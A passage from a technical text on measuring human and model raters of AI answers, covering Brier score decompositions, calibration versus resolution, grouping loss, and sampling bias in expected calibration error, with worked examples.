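|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's answer is right | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Rater C's verdict is right | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

When Rater C's ratings are scored as probabilities that the answers are right, they form two groups, with 90% of the answers right in one and 10% in the other. Both shares are 0.4 from the base rate of 0.5, so RES is 0.4² = 0.16. When the ratings are scored as confidence in the verdicts, all 100 are 0.9, so there is only one group and RES is zero. Because 90% of the verdicts are right, UNC also falls by 0.16, from 0.25 to 0.09. Rater C's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones made the verdicts more accurate, but the confidence is the same for every verdict, so it can't separate the right verdicts from the wrong ones.

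With verdict confidence, UNC depends on the rater as well as on the answers, so two people who judge the same answers will have different values if one is more accurate. UNC is also the upper limit on a rater's resolution. Someone whose verdicts are 99% right can't have a resolution above 0.0099, even if they use their confidence ratings to separate every mistake from the correct verdicts. An overseer who compares RES for verdict confidence should therefore report each rater's accuracy too.

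UNC is also hard to interpret if the event is "option A is correct" and the order of the options is arbitrary, as in the previous section. Merkle and Hartman had this problem with a forecasting tournament, where questions about elections, wars, financial markets and diseases had two to five possible outcomes. They had to average the results over many ways of matching up the options.

### What goes wrong when ratings are put into bins

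Murphy's formula is exact if all the ratings in a group are equal. Analysts often sort ratings into wider bins and use each bin's average rating as the stated probability. The three terms may then not add up to the Brier score.

If an analyst sorts Rater B's ratings into five bins of equal width, 0.80 and 0.95 both go into the top bin, which runs from 0.8 to 1. The average rating in that bin is 0.89, and 70% of the answers are right. The analyst would find a calibration error of 0.0361 and no resolution, the same as for someone who rated every answer 0.89. The terms would add up to 0.2461 instead of Rater B's actual Brier score of 0.2155.

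Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, found what is missing. The full formula for binned ratings is

Brier score = REL − RES + UNC + WBV − WBC

WBV, the within-bin variance, measures how much the ratings in the same bin differ from one another. WBC is twice the within-bin covariance, which is positive if right answers tend to have higher ratings than wrong ones in the same bin. For Rater B, WBV is 0.0054 and WBC is 0.036. Adding WBV to 0.2461 and subtracting WBC gives 0.2155. Both terms are zero when all the ratings within each bin are the same.

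Stephenson and his co-authors found the same problem in 4,928 real forecasts of whether the sea surface at points along the equator in the Pacific would be warmer than normal. The Brier score was 0.19, but with few bins the three usual terms added up to as much as 25% more than that. The two extra terms were substantial with five bins or fewer.

A small discrepancy doesn't prove that the bins are narrow enough, because the extra terms can offset each other. Siegert used five bins for 27 yearly forecasts of whether a summer would be warmer than the one before. The variance term was 0.00286 and the covariance term was 0.00293, so the sum of the usual three terms differed from the Brier score by only 0.00007.

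There are two ways to get back to three terms that add up. Stephenson and colleagues include the extra terms in the resolution, because one-to-one recalibration can't easily remove them. Siegert takes the difference between the scores of the stated and recalibrated forecasts, which puts the extra terms into the calibration error. The methods can give very different pictures of the same ratings:

| Treatment of Rater B's ratings | Calibration error | Resolution | Sum with UNC |
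|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped by stated number | 0.0655 | 0.060 | 0.2155 |
| One bin, usual three terms | 0.0361 | 0 | 0.2461 |
| One bin, Stephenson and colleagues | 0.0361 | 0.0306 | 0.2155 |
| One bin, Siegert | 0.0055 | 0 | 0.2155 |

Only the first row shows the possible gain from recalibrating 0.80 and 0.95 separately. Siegert's figure of 0.0055 is also correct, but it is the gain from replacing both numbers with 0.70, which would make Rater B's ratings the same as Rater A's. A reported REL or RES is hard to interpret without knowing which grouping was used to calculate it.

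Binning is often unnecessary with human raters. People tend to state round numbers, so a few hundred ratings may contain only about ten different values, and an analyst can treat each distinct value as its own group. Early studies of weather forecasters did this with probabilities such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Stephenson and colleagues complain that binning has since become so common that some researchers think the decomposition requires it.

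Grouping by exact value fails if nearly every rating is different, as may happen with a slider. The four ratings in the first section were 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. Each forms its own group, so the share of right answers in each group can only be 0 or 1. The recalibrated forecasts are then perfect, REL equals the whole Brier score of 0.175, and RES equals UNC at 0.25. By this calculation the rater has perfect resolution, even though they rated the wrong answer B above the right answer C.

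*Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score* describes a remedy, isotonic regression, which recalibrates the ratings so that a higher rating never gets a lower frequency. Answers B and C would break this rule, so the method pools them and gives both 0.5. Answer A gets 1 and answer D gets 0. The recalibrated score is 0.125, so the calibration error is 0.05 and the resolution is 0.125. The method doesn't require choosing bins. It also takes account of direction. If all of a rater's ratings are in reverse order, it pools them at the base rate and the resolution is zero.

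### Yates's covariance decomposition

If an analyst puts all the ratings into one bin, the five terms of Stephenson and colleagues reduce to four, because RES is zero. Yates had already arrived at these four terms by another route. His covariance decomposition is

Brier score = UNC + variance of the ratings + (mean rating − base rate)² − 2 × covariance of ratings and outcomes

It needs no groups, so it works equally well for round numbers and slider positions. For Rater B, 0.21 + 0.0054 + 0.0361 − 0.036 again gives 0.2155.

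Murphy's REL combines general over- or underconfidence with errors at particular ratings. The squared difference between the mean rating and the base rate measures the general part. Rater B's mean rating of 0.89 is 0.19 above the base rate. Subtracting 0.19 from every rating would give 0.76 and 0.61 and reduce the calibration error by 0.0361, more than half of the total. The remaining 0.0294 is due to the two ratings being too close together.

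The covariance equals UNC times the difference between the mean rating of right answers and the mean rating of wrong ones. Rater B gave right answers a mean rating of 0.916 and wrong ones 0.830, a difference of 0.086. Multiplying that by the UNC of 0.21 gives a covariance of 0.018. Unlike Murphy's resolution (RES), the covariance is negative when right answers get lower ratings on average than wrong ones. If Rater B swapped the two ratings, giving 0.80 to the better group and 0.95 to the worse one, RES would stay at 0.060 but the covariance would become −0.018.

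The covariance also depends on how far apart the ratings are. Recalibrating Rater B's ratings to 0.90 and 0.40 raises the covariance from 0.018 to 0.060, although the rater knows nothing more about the answers. Murphy's resolution is therefore the better guide to what an overseer could learn from the ratings after recalibration, while the covariance describes the ratings as given.

Variance in the ratings makes the score worse, since differences between ratings help only if they follow the outcomes. Yates calculates the smallest variance that would allow the observed gap between the mean rating when the event happened and the mean rating when it didn't, and treats the rest as scatter. In his study, 38 people at two American universities forecast 20 college basketball games. The home team won 13, so someone who gave it a 0.65 chance every time would have scored 0.2275. Only nine of the 38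 people scored better.

The best forecaster scored 0.176 despite widely scattered forecasts and a tendency to underrate home teams. This person's mean forecast was 0.28 higher for games the home team won than for games it lost. A forecaster near the middle of the ranking had a gap of only 0.026, but seldom strayed far from the average forecast and scored 0.243. Across all 38 people, the mean gap was 0.074, and the forecasts had about ten times the variance needed to produce such gaps. On average, the variance added 0.038 to the Brier score and the covariance term subtracted only 0.034, so varying the forecast from game to game made the average score slightly worse.

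### Other proper scores

Proper scores other than squared error can be split too. DeGroot and Fienberg showed in the early 1980s that any proper score for a yes-or-no event divides into a calibration part and a refinement part. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, extended the result to events with any finite number of outcomes and to all three of Murphy's terms. Pohle later covered both point forecasts, such as a forecast of average inflation, and full probability distributions.

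Bröcker's version uses two quantities that can be defined for any strictly proper score. The entropy is the expected score of someone who states the true probability. The divergence is the extra expected penalty for stating a different one. The uncertainty term is the entropy of the base rate. The calibration error is the average divergence between the stated and recalibrated forecasts, and the resolution is the average divergence between the base rate and the recalibrated forecasts. For the Brier score, the entropy of p is p(1 − p) and the divergence between p and q is (p − q)², which gives Murphy's formula.

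The logarithmic score is the other common choice. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rater gave to what happened, so lower is again better. With natural logarithms, Raters A and B come out as follows:

| Ratings | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Rater B | 0.165 | 0.147 | 0.611 | 0.629 |
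| Rater B, recalibrated | 0 | 0.147 | 0.611 | 0.464 |

The order is the same as under the Brier score. Yates preferred the Brier score for general use because one wrong answer with a rating of 1 makes the logarithmic score infinite, regardless of the rater's other answers.

Bröcker also examined when a better-informed forecaster is sure to get a better score. He calls one forecaster sufficient for another if the first's forecasts, with randomness added where needed, could reproduce the statistical behaviour of the second's. Rater B is sufficient for Rater A, because anyone with Rater B's ratings can ignore them and say 0.70. Bröcker proved that a sufficient forecaster has at least as much resolution under every strictly proper score. But if the forecasts are miscalibrated, either forecaster can have the better overall score, as with Raters A and B.

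When neither forecaster is sufficient for the other, Bröcker thought it plausible that their ranking would depend on the scoring rule. This can happen even when both are perfectly calibrated. Suppose two raters score the same 200 answers, half of which are right. The first rates 20 right answers at 1, 20 wrong answers at 0, and the other 160, half of them right, at 0.5. The second rates 100 answers at 0.75, of which 75 are right, and the other 100 at 0.25, of which 25 are right. The second rater has the better Brier score (0.1875 against 0.20), but the first has the better logarithmic score (0.555 against 0.562), because the logarithmic rule rewards justified certainty more.

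## Why a well-calibrated rater may not know which answers are wrong

Calibration requires, for example, that 70% of the answers rated 0.7 be right, but it doesn't restrict which answers go into that group. *Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) divides forecasting into two tasks: sorting cases into bins and labeling each bin with a probability. Calibration tests only the labels. A rater could sort answers by whether the question number is odd or even and still be calibrated, as long as each label matched the share of right answers in its bin.

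A rater who gives every answer the same confidence level, such as Rater A in the previous section, has a single bin and needs only that one level to be correct to be well calibrated. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point about a language model's confidence in its own answers. Knowing the average error rate is different from knowing which answers are wrong.

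### Knowing the subject but not the answer

Few people give every answer the same confidence. A more likely case is a subject-average rater, who knows only how often the AI is right in each subject. The rater in the previous section, who gave every maths answer 0.9 and every law answer 0.5, is an example. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 history answers and 60 of 100 law answers right. A subject-average rater gives every history answer 0.9 and every law answer 0.6.

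A careful reader also gives 0.9 to all the history answers but can tell some of the law answers apart. This rater gives 0.9 to 50 law answers, of which 45 are right, and 0.3 to the other 50, of which 15 are right. Here are both raters beside a constant rater:

| Rater | REL | RES | Brier score | AUC, all answers | AUC, law only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (0.75) | 0 | 0 | 0.1875 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
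| Subject-average | 0 | 0.0225 | 0.165 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Careful reader | 0 | 0.0675 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

All three raters are perfectly calibrated. The subject-average rater has some resolution overall but none within a subject. If an expert has time to recheck 20 law answers, the subject-average ratings don't help choose them, and the expert should expect to find eight wrong ones. The expert should expect to find 14 by choosing from the answers that the careful reader rated 0.3.

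Yona and colleagues report that published AUCs for language models' confidence on factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85, so the subject-average rater's overall AUC of 0.70 is within the usual range. They also simulated a well-calibrated signal with an AUC of 0.71 for a model that is wrong 25% of the time, like the AI in this example. To cut its error rate to 5%, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. An overseer using the subject-average rater can't reach 5%. The lowest error rate the overseer can reach is 10%, by accepting only the history answers and discarding all 60 right law answers.

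### Which of two calibrated raters knows more

Among calibrated raters, the idea of sufficiency from the previous section becomes an ordering called refinement. DeGroot and Fienberg (1983), in *On Comparing Probability Forecasters*, call forecaster A at least as refined as forecaster B if someone could imitate B's forecasts from A's alone. Write νA(x) for the share of A's forecasts that equal x, and h(y|x) for the chance of converting a forecast of x into y. Two conditions must hold for every y:

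- the sum over x of h(y|x)νA(x) equals νB(y)
- the sum over x of h(y|x)xνA(x) equals yνB(y)

The first condition makes each converted forecast as common as it is among B's, and the second keeps the converted forecasts calibrated.

The careful reader is more refined than the subject-average rater. We can imitate the subject-average rater by combining all 50 answers that the careful reader rated 0.3 with 50 drawn at random from the 150 rated 0.9, and relabeling all 100 as 0.6. About 15 + 45 = 60 of them will be right, as the label requires. The reverse is impossible, because no mixture of a group that is 90% right and one that is 60% right is only 30% right.

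The forecaster who always states the base rate is at the bottom of this ordering, and DeGroot and Fienberg call such a forecaster "clearly useless" to anyone who already knows the rate. The forecaster at the top says only 0 or 1 and is always correct. Both are perfectly calibrated, so a calibration score doesn't distinguish them. The ordering is only partial, because for many pairs of calibrated forecasters neither is at least as refined as the other.

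### Becoming calibrated without any knowledge

The constant rater has to know the base rate to be calibrated, but *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proves that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing it. The forecaster states a probability before each case and learns the outcome afterwards. The forecasts come from a fixed list, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the forecaster may choose among them at random. With a fine enough list, the calibration error falls below any chosen positive threshold with probability approaching 1 as the number of cases grows. This holds for every sequence of outcomes, including one chosen by an opponent who has seen all the earlier forecasts.

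The random choice is essential because an opponent who knows a forecaster's fixed rule can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 0.5 and prevent it whenever the forecast is 0.5 or more. Every forecast is then at least 0.5 away from the observed frequency, so REL is at least 0.25. When the forecaster draws at random, the opponent must fix the outcome without knowing the draw.

Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which picks the outcomes. Suppose first that Nature has to announce its strategy, which may be random. The forecaster can then work out the true chance of each outcome, round it to the nearest number on the list, and be nearly calibrated in the long run. By the minimax theorem of game theory, it makes no difference which side commits to its random strategy first, so the forecaster must have a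 random strategy that keeps the expected calibration error just as low without the announcement.

The theorem needs feedback after every forecast, so it doesn't cover a rater who learns the outcomes only at the end of a batch. Convergence can also be slow. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the original procedure's total calibration error over T forecasts grows no faster than T to the power 2/3. At that rate, cutting the average error per forecast to a tenth takes a thousand times as many forecasts. Later researchers found somewhat faster procedures. Above all, the theorem guarantees nothing about resolution. Foster and Vohra note that the calibration criterion doesn't distinguish a forecaster who knows no meteorology from one who knows the true probabilities of the weather.

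Stricter calibration checks are of limited help. Foster and Vohra describe a sequence that repeats two dry days and two wet days, with a forecast of 0.5 every day. The forecast is calibrated overall, and also on odd and even days separately. It would fail a check on days that follow two dry days, because it always rains then. But Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra proved that for any set of such checks that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, some forecasting procedure passes them all in the long run on every sequence.

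Sandroni also proved a result about any pass-or-fail test that ends after a fixed number of cases. If the test nearly always passes a forecaster who states the true probabilities, then someone who knows nothing can pass it with the same probability. A pass mark on the Brier score avoids this result only because it can fail a forecaster who states the true probabilities. On fair coin flips, for example, nobody can expect to score better than 0.25, so a pass mark of 0.2 would fail a forecaster who correctly says 0.5. The Brier score is more useful for comparing people who judged the same cases than for setting a pass mark. Foster and Hart conclude that experts should be judged by the Brier score instead of a calibration test alone.

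### What a calibrated rating can hide

*Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) describes a calibrated cancer-risk classifier that gives a probability of 0.6 to a group of patients, 60% of whom have cancer. But the group could consist of one subgroup in which everyone has cancer and another in which only 20% do. The score would then be wrong by 0.4 for every patient.

The name for this problem is grouping loss, and Rater B's loss of 0.036 from left-out information in the previous section was an example. Let S be the stated probability, Q the probability given everything observable about the case, and C the average of Q over all cases with the same S. The expected Brier score is the sum of three averages:

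- (S − C)², the calibration error
- (C − Q)², the grouping loss
- Q(1 − Q), the loss that nobody could avoid

Suppose the careful reader has used all the information in the law answers, so that Q is 0.9 for half of them and 0.3 for the rest. The subject-average rater gives them all 0.6, so the grouping loss for law is 0.3² = 0.09. The grouping loss for history is zero, so the average over both subjects is 0.045. This equals the difference between the two raters' Brier scores, and recalibration can't reduce it.

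Nobody can observe Q directly, but Perez-Lebel and colleagues show how to find a lower limit for the grouping loss. They divide the cases with the same score by some observable feature and compare how often each group is right. If answers rated 0.7 fall into two halves that are 60% and 80% right, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.01. Small subgroups also differ by chance, so the method corrects for that. The researchers found grouping loss in pretrained vision and language models, notably on data that differed from the training data.

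A second rater can expose the same kind of hidden difference. DeGroot (1987), in *A Bayesian View of Assessing Uncertainty and Comparing Expert Opinion*, gives an example with two calibrated experts who use only the probabilities 0.25 and 0.75. Applied to 16 AI answers, it works like this:

| First rater | Second rater | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 | 0 |
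| 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 |

Two raters each give 0.75 to 12 answers, of which nine are right, and 0.25 to four, of which one is right. Neither can say for certain whether any particular answer is right. Together they can identify every error, because they disagree on all the wrong answers and no others. Real raters' disagreements won't match the errors so exactly, but the example shows how much information about which answers are wrong a calibrated 0.75 can leave out.

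Grouping loss doesn't always change what an overseer should do, but *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) gives a threshold above which it must. We can apply its formula to the law answers, 60% of which are right, with an overseer who accepts any answer at least 50% likely to be right. If every law answer had a true probability of 0.5 or more, the variance of those probabilities could be at most 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04. The actual variance is 0.09, so some of the answers must be below 0.5, but an overseer who relies on the subject-average rater's 0.6 accepts them too.

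### When calibration error is the only score

If an organisation judges raters by calibration error alone, the safest policy for a rater is to report the base rate for every answer. *JUCAL* (2026) mentions that a classifier that ignores its input can achieve an ECE of zero. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves a stronger result for ECE and the other calibration measures known before the paper's own. Under these measures, replacing every rating in a set with the average rating never increases the error and often reduces it, whatever the outcomes.

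Merging groups can lower ECE because errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose the subject-average rater's probabilities are exactly right, but in one batch 88 of the 100 history answers and 63 of the 100 law answers happen to be right. The ratings of 0.9 for history and 0.6 for law are off by 0.02 and 0.03, so the ECE is 0.025. A constant rating of 0.75 has an ECE of only 0.005, because 75.5% of all the answers are right. The Brier score favors the subject-average rater, whose score is 0.170, compared with 0.185 for the constant rating.

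An organisation that keeps the raters with the lowest ECE will tend to keep those whose confidence ratings hardly vary, even if no rater cheats.

ECE can severely penalize fine distinctions. Hartline and colleagues consider cases whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, so that practically no two are equal. If every distinct number forms its own group, a forecaster who states each probability exactly has an ECE of at least 1/3, because each group contains a single outcome of 0 or 1. A forecaster who says 0.5 every time would have an expected ECE of about 0.02 on 400 cases.

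Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried the constant strategy on a standard image classifier. They measured its accuracy on 10,000 images and then used that one number as its confidence for every prediction on 40,000 others. The results, with temperature scaling (a common recalibration method) for comparison, were as follows:

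| Confidence | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 0.094 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 0.026 | 0.220 |
| Constant | 85.1% | 0.002 | 0.275 |

The constant method is the best of the three by ECE and accuracy. The Brier score here covers all 1,000 image categories, and the constant method also spread the leftover probability evenly over the categories the classifier didn't choose, which may explain part of the increase. Chidambaram and Ge point out that several influential papers on calibration reported mainly or only ECE and accuracy, which can't reveal this trick, and recommend always reporting a proper score as well.

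Forecasters who get feedback can game calibration in another way. Haghtalab and colleagues imagine events that come in threes, with a coin flip followed by an event that certainly won't happen and one that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 0.5, 0 and 1, and has some calibration error because coin flips rarely come out exactly even. A strategic forecaster also says 0.5 for the flip, but then uses its result. If the flip comes up 1, they say 0.5 for the event they know won't happen, and if it comes up 0, they say 0.5 for the one they know will. Exactly half of the events given 0.5 then happen, so the calibration error is zero. But the forecaster has misreported one event in every three, which doubles the average Brier score from 0.083 to 0.167.

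Researchers have therefore looked for truthful calibration measures, under which nobody can expect to gain by misreporting. The one designed by Hartline and colleagues splits the ratings into two bins at a random boundary. In each bin, it squares the difference between the sum of the ratings and the number of events that happened. It then adds the two squares, divides by the square of the number of cases and averages over all possible boundaries. The expected result is the true miscalibration plus a term that doesn't depend on the ratings, so stating the true probabilities is always optimal.

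This removes the reward for lying but gives little reward for knowledge. On a fixed set of answers, a rater who gives every answer the true average probability ties with one who gives each answer its own true probability, because neither is miscalibrated. If the answers are a random sample, the better-informed rater has a slight advantage, which disappears as the batch grows. Any calibration measure will have some such limit, because it is supposed to approach zero for every calibrated rater, including one who always gives the average.

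Gokul, Hu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no exactly truthful measure can also reliably separate calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts. But they found measures that come extremely close to doing both. These subtract an allowance for chance error from an ordinary calibration measure and add the Brier score with a small weight.

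### Good ranking with bad calibration

A rater can also do the opposite, sorting answers well but giving them the wrong probabilities. Foster and Hart give the example of a forecaster who says 75% on days when it always rains and 25% on days when it never does. The sorting is perfect, but REL is 1/16. The Brier score is also 1/16, far better than the 1/4 of a perfectly calibrated forecaster who says 50% every day.

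Bad labels can do more damage than that. In the previous section, they gave Rater B a slightly worse Brier score than Rater A, who gave every answer the same confidence. An overseer who took Rater B's numbers literally would accept all 200 answers, even though the order of those numbers shows where to look for errors.

In a large enough set of labelled ratings, each pattern leaves its own signs:

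| Pattern | Reliability diagram | AUC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, no resolution | one cluster of points near the base rate | near 0.5 | about equal to UNC |
| Calibrated, knows only the subject | a few points on the diagonal, each made up of whole subjects | above 0.5 overall, near 0.5 within each subject | no better than stating each subject's accuracy |
| Good ranking, bad calibration | a rising curve far from the diagonal | high, including within subjects | may be above UNC, falls sharply after recalibration |

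Another quick check is to subtract the average rating of wrong answers from the average rating of right ones. Woo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation*, had 13 language models, most of them small, write two solutions to each problem, choose the better one and state their confidence. A panel of three other models supplied the reference choice. Over 17,420 predictions, average confidence was only 0.005 higher when the model's choice matched the panel's than when it didn't. In 21 of the 52 combinations of model and benchmark, average confidence was lower when the choices matched. These results measure agreement with other models, which can be wrong, but a gap this small makes confidence almost useless for predicting even that agreement.

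The same study shows why an overall calibration figure isn't enough. The model with the lowest ECE (0.199) scored only 0.019 on a measure that requires good accuracy and good calibration within the same category of question, while another model with a worse ECE (0.260) scored 0.209. Overconfidence in some categories can cancel underconfidence in others in the overall figure. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) describes a graph that shows this. It uses observable features to split the cases in each confidence bin into two groups whose accuracy differs as much as possible, then plots each group separately. To use this graph on human ratings, an analyst would need to have recorded features such as the subject or length of each answer.

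### The rater who knows everything

A rater who knew which answers were right would rate those 1 and the rest 0, and would have perfect calibration and the highest possible resolution. Someone might object that calibration and resolution therefore can't be separate properties, since both come from knowledge.

They do meet at that extreme, but a rater can be calibrated without being anywhere near it. Bröcker proves that every conditional probability is calibrated. A rater who correctly works out how likely an answer is to be right, given what they know, will therefore be calibrated whether they know the answer, only the subject or only the base rate. Calibration shows that raters used their information correctly, but not how much they had.

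Calibration and resolution are still connected. When a rater is calibrated, the observed frequencies equal the ratings, so resolution is the variance of the ratings. The subject-average rater's ratings of 0.9 and 0.6 are each 0.15 from their mean, so the resolution is 0.15² = 0.0225. DeGroot therefore says that, among calibrated experts, the best are those whose predictions vary most. If a rater is not calibrated, widely spread ratings may only reflect overconfidence.

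Merkle and Hartman note that in actual forecasts, better calibration tends to go with worse discrimination. But Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster who gets feedback can remove the penalty for miscalibration in the long run without losing the value of the original sorting. The forecaster does this by replacing each forecast with how often the event happened on past occasions when that forecast was made.

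A rater also needs to know more to be calibrated on smaller groups of answers. The constant rater fails when history and law are checked separately. The subject-average rater passes that check but would fail a separate check on law answers that cite nonexistent cases, if those are wrong more often than other law answers. Multicalibration is the computer science term for calibration within every subgroup that an efficient procedure can pick out. If the subgroups were so fine that each contained only right answers or only wrong ones, a rater would have to know which answers were wrong to pass.

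## Measuring calibration from a limited number of ratings

In the examples so far, the share of right answers at each rating was known exactly. An overseer has to estimate it, often from a few dozen ratings per person. If a rater gives 0.7 to only four answers, the observed share can be 50% or 75% but never 70%, so even a perfectly calibrated rater will seem miscalibrated. The usual formulas count this sampling noise as both miscalibration and resolution.

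### Expected calibration error

The most widely used calibration measure in machine learning is the expected calibration error (ECE). The analyst sorts the N ratings into bins and computes

ECE = the sum over all bins of (nₖ/N)|Pₖ − fₖ|

where bin k contains nₖ ratings, Pₖ is their mean and fₖ is the share of them for which the event happened.

According to *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht named the measure in 2015, and Guo and colleagues made it popular in 2017 with a paper on the poor calibration of modern neural networks. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues report in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2022) that the most common version still uses 15 bins of equal width. Lane counts 82 major calibration measures and says that researchers have proposed about ten new ones a year since the 2017 paper.

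The name "expected calibration error" (ECE) is slightly misleading, because the formula only estimates the true calibration error from a sample. The true error is an average over all the answers a rater might judge. Roelofs and colleagues therefore prefer to read ECE as "estimated calibration error".

### Bins that are too wide

Suppose a rater rates 100 answers at 0.62, and 78 of them are right, then rates another 100 at 0.78, and 62 of them are right. Each rating differs by 0.16 from the share of answers with that rating that are right. With five bins of equal width, all 200 ratings fall in the bin from 0.6 to 0.8. Their mean is 0.70 and 70% of the answers are right, so the ECE is zero. With ten bins, the two ratings fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.16.

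Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, proved that with unlimited data, the binned calibration error is never higher than the true error. They also showed that for any set of bins and a classifier whose outputs vary continuously, there is a case in which the binned error is zero but the true error is at least 0.49. They found a smaller gap in an image classifier that they had recalibrated. On 25,000 test images, 15 bins gave a calibration error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice as high.

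### Bins that are too narrow

More bins mean fewer ratings in each, and therefore more noise. Suppose that a rater is perfectly calibrated and that an analyst divides N ratings into B bins of equal size. Each bin has N/B ratings, and the chance that an answer is right is close to p in every bin. The observed share of right answers in a bin then varies around the true one with a standard deviation of √(Bp(1 − p)/N). For a normal distribution, the average absolute deviation is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected gap in each bin is therefore

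√(2Bp(1 − p)/(πN))

and because ECE is the average of these gaps, this is also the expected ECE. For p = 0.7 it gives the following values:

| Ratings | 2 bins | 5 bins | 10 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.082 | 0.129 | 0.183 |
| 400 | 0.026 | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| 4,000 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.018 |

With 40 ratings and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated rater has an expected ECE of about 0.18, almost the same as the 0.19 for Rater B, who is badly miscalibrated. This approximation is close even with four ratings per bin, where an exact calculation gives 0.185. Halving the sampling noise takes four times as many ratings.

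The bias is worst for calibrated raters because deviations in either direction count as error. If a rater is truly 0.25 too confident, noise sometimes makes the gap look bigger and sometimes smaller, and these effects mostly cancel. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows this with a language model's confidence on a test for gender bias, using 100 random subsets of each size from 771 test items. The average ECE was 0.263 for subsets of 50 and 0.240 for subsets of 500, so the small samples overstated it by only about a tenth. ECE varied much more between subsets of 50, with a standard deviation of 0.038, than between subsets of 500, where it was 0.008. Fresh samples of 500 would vary more than that, because subsets of 500 drawn from the same 771 items overlap heavily.

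No number of bins avoids both errors. *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026) finds that once the bins are fine enough to show a miscalibration, quadrupling their number halves the signal-to-noise ratio. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, but it also depends on the true calibration curve, which the analyst doesn't know.

If ratings vary continuously, no method can reliably estimate calibration error without further assumptions. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) restates a theorem about ratings that can take any value in some interval around a number c. For every method of estimating the squared calibration error, there is a case in which the estimate is wrong on average by at least c(1 − c)/2, however large the sample. When c is 0.5, this bound is 0.125. The problem arises because answers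 rated 0.701 and 0.702 may not be right equally often. A rater who uses only round numbers avoids it, because ratings accumulate at each number and the observed share of right answers approaches the true share.

### The same noise in REL and RES

Grouping answers by exact confidence value doesn't remove sampling noise from Murphy's terms. If a group has n answers and its true share correct is p, the squared difference between the observed share and p averages p(1 − p)/n. The group's weight is n/N, where N is the total number of ratings, so noise adds p(1 − p)/N to REL on average, whatever the group's size. With 40 ratings in 10 groups and accuracy near 70% in each, noise adds 10 × 0.21/40, or about 0.053.

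A rater with no resolution has an apparent RES of 9 × 0.21/40, or about 0.047. The factor is 9 instead of 10 because RES measures distance from the observed base rate, which is calculated from the same answers. The subject-average rater in the previous section had a real resolution of 0.0225, so someone who rates at random can appear to have about twice that rater's resolution.

UNC comes out about 0.005 too low. The three errors cancel, so the Brier score itself has no such bias. AUC has none either, since an uninformative rater's average AUC is 0.5 in samples of any size. But AUC is noisy. With 28 right and 12 wrong answers, its standard error is about 0.1, so an uninformative rater could easily get 0.6.

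Ferro and Fricker (2012), in *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, showed that the standard formulas overestimate REL and underestimate UNC but can be wrong in either direction for RES. If a rater uses two ratings equally often and the answers are right 95% of the time at one and 5% at the other, a random sample of 40 understates RES by about 0.004 on average. To correct the three terms, first estimate the noise from the observed frequencies:

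noise = the sum over all groups with at least two answers of (nₖ/N) × fₖ(1 − fₖ)/(nₖ − 1)

Then, with b as the observed base rate:

- corrected REL = REL − noise
- corrected RES = RES − noise + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)
- corrected UNC = UNC + b(1 − b)/(N − 1)

The corrected terms still add up to the same total. Ferro and Fricker proved that no version of the split can be completely unbiased, but theirs has smaller biases. A group with a single answer gets no correction, so the method works badly if most ratings are unique.

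Here is a new rater, Rater D, with 40 ratings:

| Answer probability | Answers | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 |

Every rating is 0.1 away from the observed share, so the ECE is 0.10. The noise term is 0.022, and the correction has these effects:

| | REL | RES | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.210 | 0.205 |
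| Corrected | −0.012 | −0.001 | 0.215 | 0.205 |

True values of REL and RES can't be negative, but an estimate is negative when the observed term is smaller than the estimated effect of noise. Rater D may be miscalibrated and may have some resolution, but these 40 ratings show neither. An analyst who reports on one rater can replace a negative estimate with zero. When averaging over many raters, the analyst should keep the negative estimates, because removing them would bring the bias back.

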